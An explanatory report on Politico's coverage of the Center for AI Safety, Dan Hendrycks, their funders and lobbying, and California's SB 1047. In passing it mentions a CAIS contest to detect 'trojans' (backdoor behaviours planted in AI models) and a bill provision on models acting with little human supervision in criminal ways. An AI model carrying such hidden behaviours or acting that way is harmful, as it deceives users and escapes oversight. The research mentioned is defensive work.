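# Politico's reporting on the Center for AI Safety and Dan Hendrycks, 2023 to 2025

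## The Center for AI Safety, its 2023 statement and its funders

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that studies the risks of artificial intelligence, supports other researchers in the field and argues for policies to reduce those risks. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who runs the organisation, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022. CAIS became widely known in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction and persuaded the heads of the leading AI companies to sign it. Its sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, lobbies legislators.

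Politico is a news organisation that legislators, their staff and lobbyists read closely. From 2023 it covered CAIS mostly as part of a larger story about who pays for AI safety advocacy in Washington and in Sacramento, California's capital. Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, did much of this reporting. The descriptions of Politico's articles here are based on other publications' accounts, checked against tax filings, grant pages and legislative records.

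### Hendrycks and the founding of CAIS

Hendrycks received a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022, when many people who built language models were already using his work. He co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced GELU, a mathematical function that sets how strongly a unit in a neural network responds to its input. He also led the 2020 paper on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects that became a standard way to compare models. This work had earned him a technical reputation, independent of any warnings about extinction, before he turned to advocacy.

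Hendrycks worries about AI largely because of competition. By September 2023, when TIME profiled him, he was also advising Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. In the profile, he called competitive pressure the largest risk factor, and he expected it to be worse between armed forces than between companies. He thought that without strong international coordination there would be an arms race, with an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity.

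CAIS started as a small research group. Its 2022 tax filing, excerpted in Intellispect's *Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, shows five employees and $816,760 of spending in the months after its formation in April. CAIS spent the money on things like a workshop at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS and a contest to detect "trojans", hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. It also started a fellowship for philosophers. It reported no fees to lobbyists.

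Research remained a large part of the work afterwards. *AISN #45* (2024), a newsletter in which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reviews its year, divides the organisation's work into research, field-building and advocacy. By then about 350 researchers had used the computing cluster it runs for outside scientists. Its own staff had helped develop "circuit breakers", a technique that interrupts a model as it starts to produce dangerous output, and a set of 3,668 questions that test models on making weapons and mounting cyberattacks. Politico focused on the advocacy, the newest of the three activities, which CAIS later moved partly into a separate organisation.

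### The Statement on AI Risk

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." David Krueger, then an academic at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to a long letter. In the preamble, CAIS wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to make that easier and to show those who were worried how many others shared their concern.

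The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed four signatories first: Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing; Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI; and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories on the first day, and by September TIME reported more than 500. Undark noted that they included a sitting member of Congress and a former state supreme court justice. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune was by then funding much of CAIS's work, also signed.

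Some people took the sentence as a sincere warning from those best placed to give one. Hendrycks presented it that way. He told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. Others suspected a bid for publicity or an attempt at regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain, for example by keeping out competitors.

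The suspicion had some basis. Gizmodo's *AI Leaders Warn Technology Will Destroy the World* (2023) recounted that earlier that month Altman had asked Congress to create an agency to regulate AI, and OpenAI had argued that companies should need a licence to work on "super intelligence". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also been to the White House to discuss regulation. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* explained that such rules could help the companies because large firms already have compliance departments, while start-ups and developers who give their models away do not. Critics in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* objected instead that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms, exploited labour and heavy energy use.

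Regulatory capture is a weak explanation for the statement, which is a single sentence and proposes no agency, licence or rule. According to Vincent, CAIS approached the executives and persuaded them to sign. Hinton had left Google that same month so that he could speak freely, and many of the academics who signed had no company to protect. Not everyone in the industry signed. Microsoft's chief technology officer did, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not, and he dismissed the idea of extinction in an interview that June. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, a later version of the argument, attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and omits CAIS, which wrote and published it.

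A milder version of this criticism is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, told TheWrap that people who warn of doom "could be unintentionally aiding big tech firms". Whether he was right depends on which rules the campaigners went on to seek and whether the big companies wanted them.

### A charity and its lobbying arm

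American tax law treats CAIS and the CAIS Action Fund differently. CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct gifts to it from their taxable income. In exchange, it must stay out of election campaigns and limit its lobbying. The default rule is vague, saying only that lobbying may not make up a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. A charity can instead choose a formula that lets it spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its yearly spending on its mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. Under the formula, CAIS could have spent roughly $147,500 on lobbying, based on its 2022 spending.

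The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) advocacy organisation. It can lobby without limit in pursuit of its stated purpose, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Neither kind of organisation has to publish its donors' names. Outsiders mostly learn them when foundations disclose their own grants, and gifts from individuals may never become public.

CAIS's leaders formed the CAIS Action Fund in July 2023, two months after the statement. They almost certainly created it for the work listed in its first tax filing, in Intellispect's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Inc*, which was "advocacy and lobbying to raise awareness of AI risks and promote legislation". Hendrycks became its unpaid president, working five hours a week, and in September the Fund hired Varun Krovi as executive director. It raised $718,870 that year and spent $139,139, none of it on outside lobbyists.

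In 2024 the Fund had income of $3.58 million and spent $2.39 million, including $501,237 in fees to outside lobbyists, according to its tax return on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit tax filings. A charity using the formula would need to spend about $7 million a year on its mission before it could lobby on that scale, so the separate legal form made a practical difference. The Fund, not CAIS, also co-sponsored SB 1047, the 2024 California bill on the largest AI models.

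In its review of 2024, the Center for AI Safety says the Fund launched that year. The Fund most likely had formally existed for some time before its public debut at a Washington event in July 2024, where Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Representative French Hill, a Republican, spoke.

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy's grants

Most of the early money that can be traced came from donors in or close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Its supporters compare causes by how much a given sum achieves. Many give to global health, where a cheap mosquito net can save a child's life. Others believe preventing human extinction matters more, because everyone who might live in the future depends on it, and some of them came to see AI as the most likely cause of extinction. People arguing about the money often overlook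 that accepting a grant from such a donor doesn't mean the recipient shares the donor's beliefs.

The largest grantmaker with ties to the movement is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money, much of it through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy paid to start the Horizon fellowship, which places technology specialists in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks.

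Between November 2022 and October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to CAIS, worth $12,485,288 in all. Its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists all four amounts. The dates of the second and third grants come from Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* and *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
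|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Fellowship for philosophers, a workshop, and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support, as an "exit grant" |

The four grants were very large for CAIS. The first alone was more than six times what it spent in 2022. None was specifically for lobbying, although from April 2023 the descriptions of CAIS's work include "advocacy" alongside research and field-building. All four went to the charity, so they are not evidence of who funds the Action Fund, whose 2024 return has the word "restricted" where the contributors' names would be.

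An exit grant is a last payment that gives the recipient time to find other funders. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes the grant as about one year of operating support and gives no reason for the exit. Open Philanthropy was ending its support for CAIS just as Politico was starting to write about Open Philanthropy's money in Washington. "Funded by Open Philanthropy" was a fair description of CAIS in 2023 but became less accurate each year after that.

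Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, compiled from grantmakers' tax filings, lists other funders. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $2.5 million over 2023 and 2024. It manages funds for individual donors, so its name gives little indication of whose money it was. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 for safety research in 2024, about a seventh of the recorded grant money for that year. That gift could feed suspicion that CAIS serves the AI companies, but it came after the statement and was small compared with what Moskovitz and Tuna had given. The compilation is incomplete, since it omits the exit grant.

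### The FTX money

CAIS's other big early backer was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. A jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. In *Hard Numbers*, Nover called him a devotee of effective altruism. FTX executives had set up a charitable programme, the Future Fund, with $30 million earmarked for AI safety, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*.

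On 25 October 2023 the managers who had taken over the bankrupt exchange FTX asked a Delaware court for a subpoena against CAIS. They were tracing money that had left FTX before the collapse, and they put the transfers to CAIS at $6.5 million or more, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payments ran from May to September 2022, beginning within weeks of CAIS's formation. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) quoted the managers' complaint that CAIS had "rejected the Debtors' requests to voluntarily provide an accounting" of the money, despite a phone call in August and emails in October. The complaint comes from the managers' motion for the subpoena, so it gives only their side.

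CAIS reported contributions of $6,658,500 for 2022. If it recorded the FTX transfers as income that year, they made up nearly all of that total, and CAIS must have recorded Open Philanthropy's first grant later. This is consistent with Grantable's compilation, which places that grant in 2023. CAIS still held $5.9 million in cash at the end of 2022, so most of the FTX money was probably unspent when the exchange failed.

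It is unclear whether CAIS ever returned any of its FTX money. The Alignment Research Center, another AI safety nonprofit, had received $1.25 million from the Future Fund and committed in *Funding from FTX* to set it aside. According to a 2024 update, it returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative costs. It explained that the decision was easy because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters, and that groups that had already spent theirs faced a harder moral question. The estate's time for suing recipients in the United States generally ran out in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy, which prompted the Effective Altruism Forum post *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

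## Politico's reports on AI safety money in Washington, 2023 to 2024

### The reports of 2023

Politico's first long report on this subject, by Laurie Clarke on 14 September 2023, was about London. It described how Silicon Valley figures who feared an AI catastrophe were shaping the plans of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, who was about to host an international summit on AI safety. A month later Bordelon began asking who was bringing these fears to politicians in Washington and who was paying them to do it.

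His article of 13 October 2023 was mainly about the Horizon fellowship. Lazzaro (2023) summarised it for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were running the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees that were helping to develop AI rules.

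Lazzaro called this influence covert, which goes too far, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows. Bordelon's contribution was to match the fellows to the offices where AI law was taking shape. CAIS, which Open Philanthropy also funded, doesn't appear in Lazzaro's summary.

Bordelon wrote several more articles that December. On the 3rd he reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were also funding key congressional staff in the AI debate. In the middle of the month he covered the role of RAND, a large research organisation that advises the American government, in President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October. On the 26th he reported that members of Congress had warned a federal science agency about an AI grant to RAND. His last article of the year was about the culture clash between Washington's policy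 world and the AI campaigners who had arrived from Silicon Valley.

The RAND story had the best evidence of influence. Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, told an internal meeting that October that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The head of a think tank has reasons to talk up its importance to staff, and "informed" could describe a small contribution or a large one. Still, Matheny himself claimed a part in the policy, which critics usually have to infer.

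### Registered lobbyists and the industry's reply

Politico made CAIS's lobbying arm a main subject in February 2024, when it reported that the CAIS Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy, two nonprofits with money from technology billionaires, had begun to lobby Washington directly. The Center for AI Policy is separate from CAIS despite the similar name. Many critics saw the effort as a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition, according to *AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Are Ramping Up Their Efforts* (Schonauer, 2024), a short notice in a newsletter for photographers.

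Both groups were asking for more regulation, so that accusation makes sense only if campaigners were offering rules on remote dangers in place of rules on present ones, or if they wanted rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow.

The Action Fund's federal lobbying registration took effect on 11 September 2023, the month it hired Varun Krovi. It registered as its own client, as organisations do when their own staff lobby. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* gives a little more detail about what such groups asked for. It lists one lobbyist, Jakub Kraus, and one bill, Senator Brian Schatz's AI Labeling Act of 2023, which was about telling people when content was made by AI and had little to do with extinction.

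By May 2024 Bordelon was reporting that opponents of strict AI safety rules had the advantage. IBM and Meta led their loose campaign, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35* (2024) relayed Politico's estimate that these groups had spent "tens of millions of dollars" to block such rules and turn lawmakers' attention to China. IBM's chief lobbyist, Christopher Padilla, told Bordelon that its lobbyists had outmanoeuvred the safety groups, which had fewer connections in Washington and knew less about how the city worked. CAIS disclosed in the newsletter that its own Action Fund also lobbied.

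Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, had signed CAIS's Statement on AI Risk and had once said that advanced AI "freaked" him out. In 2024, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico that someone would have to show him which danger a law was meant to prevent before he could legislate, and that fear of advanced models was not enough. His Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, called licences for the most advanced models "the wrong path".

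### Testing the argument

The articles on safety money add up to an argument, partly Bordelon's and partly that of the critics he quoted:

1. A funder worried about catastrophe pays for congressional aides and policy experts.
2. These people push policymakers to concentrate on long-term risks.
3. Long-term risks crowd out the harms that AI is already causing.
4. The rules that result favour large AI companies, and the funder has ties to those companies.

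According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave it another $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon has never hidden what the money is for. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation written for donors, says Horizon has placed more than 50 fellows and argues that the government badly needs them, because fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go to work there. Senator Ted Cruz has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Founders Pledge was raising money for Horizon, so it had a strong incentive to describe it favorably, but the shortage of expertise is real and helps to explain why offices of both parties took fellows.

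It is much harder to show that the fellows pushed their offices towards long-term risk. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that the host office decides what they work on. It also says it doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs. By late 2025 it had placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones. A person close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and a few had published essays against its more apocalyptic claims.

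These replies don't settle the matter, because a programme can end up with like-minded people without screening anyone, depending on who hears about it and who applies. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow who did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Many effective altruists want tight controls on selling advanced chips to China, but so do many national security hawks who have no interest in effective altruism, which makes it hard to trace the policy to the fellowship. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced a bill to put American chip buyers ahead of foreign ones. Banks's office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

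Todd Young's comments to Politico are evidence against the fellowships having a strong effect. Young, one of the senators in the October article, had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow in 2023. The following spring, he said that the more people learned about AI models, the more comfortable they were that the government's existing steps were broadly right.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, also objects on principle, whatever the fellows believe. He thinks it is improper for them to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. "That is a conflict of interest," Stretton said, describing the fellows as staff whom the AI industry had inserted into Congress. That description fits Blumenthal's aide from OpenAI better than it fits most of the others, whose salaries came from a philanthropist. But his underlying point seems right, because an aide paid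 by an outside funder has a reason to keep that funder happy. The arrangement is legal mainly because Congress allows it. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which both Lazzaro and the Examiner cite, lets nonprofits cover such salaries.

The claim that long-term risk crowds out present harms is an inference, and probably the weakest part of the argument. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, complained to Politico of a push to make long-term risk "the only thing we should care about". Congress has limited time, and discussing extinction leaves less of it for problems such as biased hiring software. To show crowding out, though, someone would need to identify a measure on present harms that failed because lawmakers were busy with distant ones. Biden's order, the document this network had the best claim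 to have influenced, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but it also dealt at length with discrimination, privacy and workers.

The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on present harms that was about social media more than AI, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but died in the House. Minkin (2025), in *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums*, written for the reform group Issue One, quoted a colleague who blamed technology companies' money. Issue One campaigned for the bill and isn't neutral, but this is the usual explanation for why such bills fail, and it doesn't depend on a theory about extinction.

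The claim about favouring large companies is based on Open Philanthropy's connections to OpenAI and Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, had sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would put "unique hurdles and costs" on companies that already have vast resources, like OpenAI and Anthropic. He said smaller developers would gain because their less dangerous systems would be exempt. Venkatasubramanian thought any limit on who may work on risky AI would instead give today's leaders the advantage.

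Both could be right, because they were talking about different competitors. A rule that applies only above a very high level of computing power places no burden on a small start-up today, but it does burden a company trying to catch up with OpenAI. A licence would burden that company more than a duty to test and report, because a regulator can refuse a licence. Blumenthal's proposal was therefore more open to this objection than a reporting rule would have been.

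The theory that strict rules would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't fit the companies' behaviour very well. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, reported for TIME that AI companies that welcomed regulation in public tended to argue in private meetings for very permissive or voluntary rules. The ties are documented, but the favourable rules remained a prediction, since Congress passed no licensing law in the period these articles cover.

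### The complaint of a double standard

Many effective altruists thought the coverage was unfair. When someone posted the May 2024 article on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, a reader commented that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as strange and possibly nefarious. Others had accused Politico of bad faith after the October article. But one reader of the October article, who thought the Horizon fellowship no more questionable than the usual ways companies and foundations seek influence in Congress, still considered the investments, board seats and marriage reasonable for a reporter to raise.

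Politico's record is fairly good evidence against the charge. In 2021 it had reported on technology companies hiring away congressional staff, and in December 2022 on Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, helping to pay for dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. The Horizon story followed naturally from the Schmidt one, which had nothing to do with effective altruism. Seven weeks after the Horizon article, Bordelon wrote a separate article about the fellows funded by Google and Microsoft. His wording was also even-handed. In October he wrote of a "powerful influence network" around Open Philanthropy, and in May of a "new influence web" around IBM and Meta.

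The complaint is stronger on proportion. From October 2023 to May 2024, Politico ran about five Washington articles mainly about safety campaigners and their funders, and two mainly about industry. But Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024) found that corporations and their trade groups had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in 2023. Only a fifth of AI lobbyists worked for the technology industry, and banks, hospitals, defence firms and others had hired most of the rest. Henshall counted 451 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022, and *AI Lobby Expands* (2024) put the number above 550 for the first half of 2024 alone.

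Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the position of academics to explaining something to another person in the front row "of a heavy metal concert", according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* (2024). Tegmark is himself a participant in the debate, since he also runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. AI lobbying has grown since then. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* reports that a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI at least once in 2025. Bloomberg Government puts lobbying firms' income from AI since the start of 2023 at nearly $300 million.

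A reporter can reasonably answer that news is what readers don't already know. Everyone in Washington knew that Meta had lobbyists, and few people had heard of Horizon. But someone who read only the late 2023 articles could easily have concluded that the safety groups were the bigger spenders.

### The Action Fund's spending beside the companies'

The Action Fund's tax returns put limits on how much it could have spent on lobbying. They list its total spending for 2023, which must be more than it spent on lobbying late that year, and its fees to outside lobbyists for 2024. The table compares those amounts with the federal lobbying totals in Axios' *2023 tech lobbying in review* (2024) and *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025).

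| Organisation | Late 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund | Under $139,139 | $501,237 in outside fees |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.7 million |
| Microsoft | $2.1 million | $9.5 million |
| Meta | $4.7 million | $24.2 million |

The late 2023 figures for Microsoft and Meta cover October to December. OpenAI's figure covers the whole year, but Minkin dates the company's first federal lobbyists to November 2023, so nearly all of it probably falls in the same months.

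Meta therefore spent at least 33 times as much as the Action Fund in late 2023, and about 48 times the Fund's outside fees in 2024. OpenAI spent more than three times those fees. The 2024 comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because their totals should include their own lobbyists' pay and the Fund's figure doesn't. The return on Siviq lists two senior staff, Krovi and the policy counsel Nathan Calvin, with combined pay of about $426,000. Counting all of that pay as lobbying would bring the Fund's total to roughly $930,000, a little over half of OpenAI's. The Fund also paid $476,914 for legal services and $765,098 for other services that the return doesn't itemise. If every dollar the Fund spent that year had gone on lobbying, it would have outspent OpenAI, but Meta would still have spent ten times as much as the Fund.

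The comparison is also distorted in the other direction, because all the Fund's work was about AI, whereas Meta also lobbied on issues like children's safety and privacy. As Henshall points out, nobody knows how much of the companies' spending concerned AI. Meta would have matched the Fund's outside fees if just 2% of its 2024 lobbying spending had gone to AI, and Microsoft if about 5% had. The Fund was also backing SB 1047 in Sacramento that year, so it probably didn't spend all of its half a million dollars in Washington.

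The companies' totals vary by source. Minkin puts Microsoft's 2024 total at $10.4 million and OpenAI's at $1.8 million. The Center for AI Policy, which argued that industry was drowning out safety groups, put OpenAI's total at $380,000 for 2023, well above Axios' figure, and $1.13 million for 2024, well below Axios' figure. Its 2024 number probably covers only part of the year. Its 2023 number may count outside firms' fees twice, since a company's own report is supposed to include them. These differences don't change the order of the table.

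Federal lobbying reports are imprecise. Lobbyists round their quarterly figures to the nearest $10,000, according to ProPublica, which runs a public database of the reports. An organisation with its own lobbyists needn't report a quarter in which it spends less than $13,000, and some filers mistakenly include work on state laws.

The larger gap in lobbying reports is spending that the law doesn't count as lobbying. The reports leave out grants to think tanks and fellows' salaries, because a fellow who helps draft a senator's bill is working for the senator. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than the $9 million Microsoft spent on federal lobbying that year, but no lobbying report would show it. This is the best justification for Bordelon's interest in the fellowships, since anyone who read only lobbying reports would have thought Moskovitz and Tuna were very minor players.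 Companies can also fund congressional fellows without adding to their lobbying totals. Those totals exclude campaign contributions too, and the Center for AI Policy counted more than $1.5 million of those from Microsoft's political action committee over 2023 and 2024.

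## SB 1047 and Hendrycks's ties to AI companies, 2023 to 2024

### Advising xAI

Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023 as a rival to OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reported on 12 July that the company's website named Hendrycks as an adviser. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had already warned in its newsletter that spring that a new Musk company would increase competition between AI developers and leave less time for safety. According to TIME, Hendrycks had emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company planned to approach safety, which led to the job. Hendrycks took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest. CAIS disclosed both terms in its newsletter in July.

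Some people who worked on AI safety thought Hendrycks had made a mistake by publicly tying himself to xAI. CAIS had just persuaded the heads of rival companies to sign a joint statement, and these critics wanted it to remain neutral so that anyone could work with it. They argued that a public tie to one company would make legislators suspect CAIS's motives, and that xAI could dismiss safety concerns by pointing to Hendrycks. They also thought little of Musk's safety plan, which was to build an AI so curious about the universe that it would want to keep humans around.

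Hendrycks told TIME that Musk's resources would probably make xAI a top company, and that he would rather be there advising it on safety. He said he had raised the danger of competition at their first meeting, and that Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race". This is a reasonable argument for advising xAI, but it doesn't resolve the worry about neutrality. Refusing equity removed the financial motive, but Hendrycks still had access to Musk, which an advocate might be reluctant to lose.

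VentureBeat instead criticised the appointment as a sign that fears of extinction now had a foothold at all four of the best-known AI companies. It also linked Hendrycks to effective altruism through CAIS's funding. He had told the Boston Globe that he was never an adherent, although he has said that 80,000 Hours, a careers programme from that movement, got him interested in AI safety.

The xAI role mattered more in 2024, when Hendrycks campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill that would regulate xAI along with its competitors. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) emphasised that people connected to Musk were backing the bill. Musk later endorsed it. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill and relied on anonymous allies for much of his account, guessed that Hendrycks deserved a lot of the credit for the endorsement. If so, his xAI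 role helped the campaign win a powerful supporter, but it also gave opponents a reason to ask whose interests he was serving.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that both houses passed, covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by training a covered model further, if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

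The bill was about "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model that acted with little human supervision and did things that would be crimes if a person did them.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests for critical harms. Before release, the developer would have to run those tests, keep the results and put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It would also have to publish its protocol, with trade secrets and other sensitive parts removed, and report serious safety incidents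 to the state within 72 hours. The bill also protected whistleblowers and set out plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups.

Legislators changed the bill's oversight system several times. The March version, analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), set up a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Compulsory outside audits were added in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The 3 July version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the audits but dropped the plan for the state to accredit auditors. In August, after talks with the industry, Wiener accepted larger changes, which Tech Policy Press summarised.

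| Version | Who oversees developers | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Frontier Model Division, with developers certifying safety under penalty of perjury | Audits "as appropriate"; the division may accredit outside certifiers |
| June 2024 | The same division, under a new board | From 2028, a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release |
| 3 July 2024 | The same division and board | From 2028, a yearly compliance audit, without state accreditation |
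| Final, August 2024 | Attorney General, with no Frontier Model Division and no perjury penalty | From 2026, a yearly compliance audit under state regulations |

The August changes also limited when the Attorney General could act. Under the final text, the Attorney General could still seek a fine if a violation created an imminent threat to public safety, and could ask a court to stop a violation. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* slightly overstated the change when it reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just above the bill's threshold, the first fine could be about $10 million.

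Wiener told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom while California had a large budget deficit. The changes also won over Anthropic, which had written to him in July that it couldn't support the bill as it stood. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with the theory that safety campaigners were helping the biggest AI companies capture their regulators.

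### Who wrote the bill

In California, a co-sponsor is an outside group that formally backs a bill and often helps to draft it. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors: the CAIS Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that works on economic policy. According to Astral Codex Ten, the idea for CalCompute came from the economic group, and someone merged that group's wish list with the safety campaigners' proposals.

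Accounts differ on how much the Action Fund contributed to drafting SB 1047. Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of the bill, wrote that the Fund had written it "in all but name". In *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, Goldman (2024) credited Hendrycks with "a big role" in the drafting. Nathan Calvin, the Fund's policy counsel, described a smaller role for the Fund on a podcast in May 2024. He said Wiener had published an outline in 2023 and asked the co-sponsors to help flesh it out. The Fund gave technical advice, he said, but Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on what went in.

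These accounts are compatible. A senator's office is unlikely to have come up with a threshold of 10^26 operations by itself, and Wiener could have taken most of the technical content from his advisers while still deciding what to keep. The Fund didn't control the text by the summer, when an Assembly committee added the audit requirement and Wiener weakened enforcement to satisfy critics. Its influence was probably greatest before the bill was public, the period outsiders know least about.

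Calvin also said CAIS created the Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help. Wiener then approached the new organisation about co-sponsoring the bill. This makes the Fund look more like a group that a legislator had sought out than an outside group that arrived in Sacramento with a finished law.

Hendrycks campaigned openly for SB 1047. Soon after Wiener introduced the bill, Hendrycks posted a long defence of its provisions and linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that asked readers to contact their legislators. On 2 July he testified for the bill before a legislative committee.

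### The Gray Swan dispute

Hendrycks co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing AI models and making them safer, and was listed on its website as "Chief Strategy Advisor". The company operated in secret until its public launch in mid-July 2024, when SB 1047 was partway through the Assembly.

Pirate Wires broke the story that week. Brandon Gorrell argued there that Hendrycks had helped write a bill that would force AI developers to buy safety services, and that he owned part of Gray Swan, a company that could sell them. Gorrell said two of its products, Shade and Cygnet, were well placed for the new market. He added that Hendrycks could gain great power over the industry if Gray Swan's methods became the standard way to comply.

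Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits were the kind the accountancy firm PwC carries out. An auditor would check whether a company had done what it said it would, without judging whether its tests were good enough. He said Gray Swan had no plan to offer these audits and that he, as an adviser, took no part in any such work. Gorrell wasn't satisfied, noting that a plan can change and that even an accountant's audit would depend on test data, which a tool like Shade could supply.

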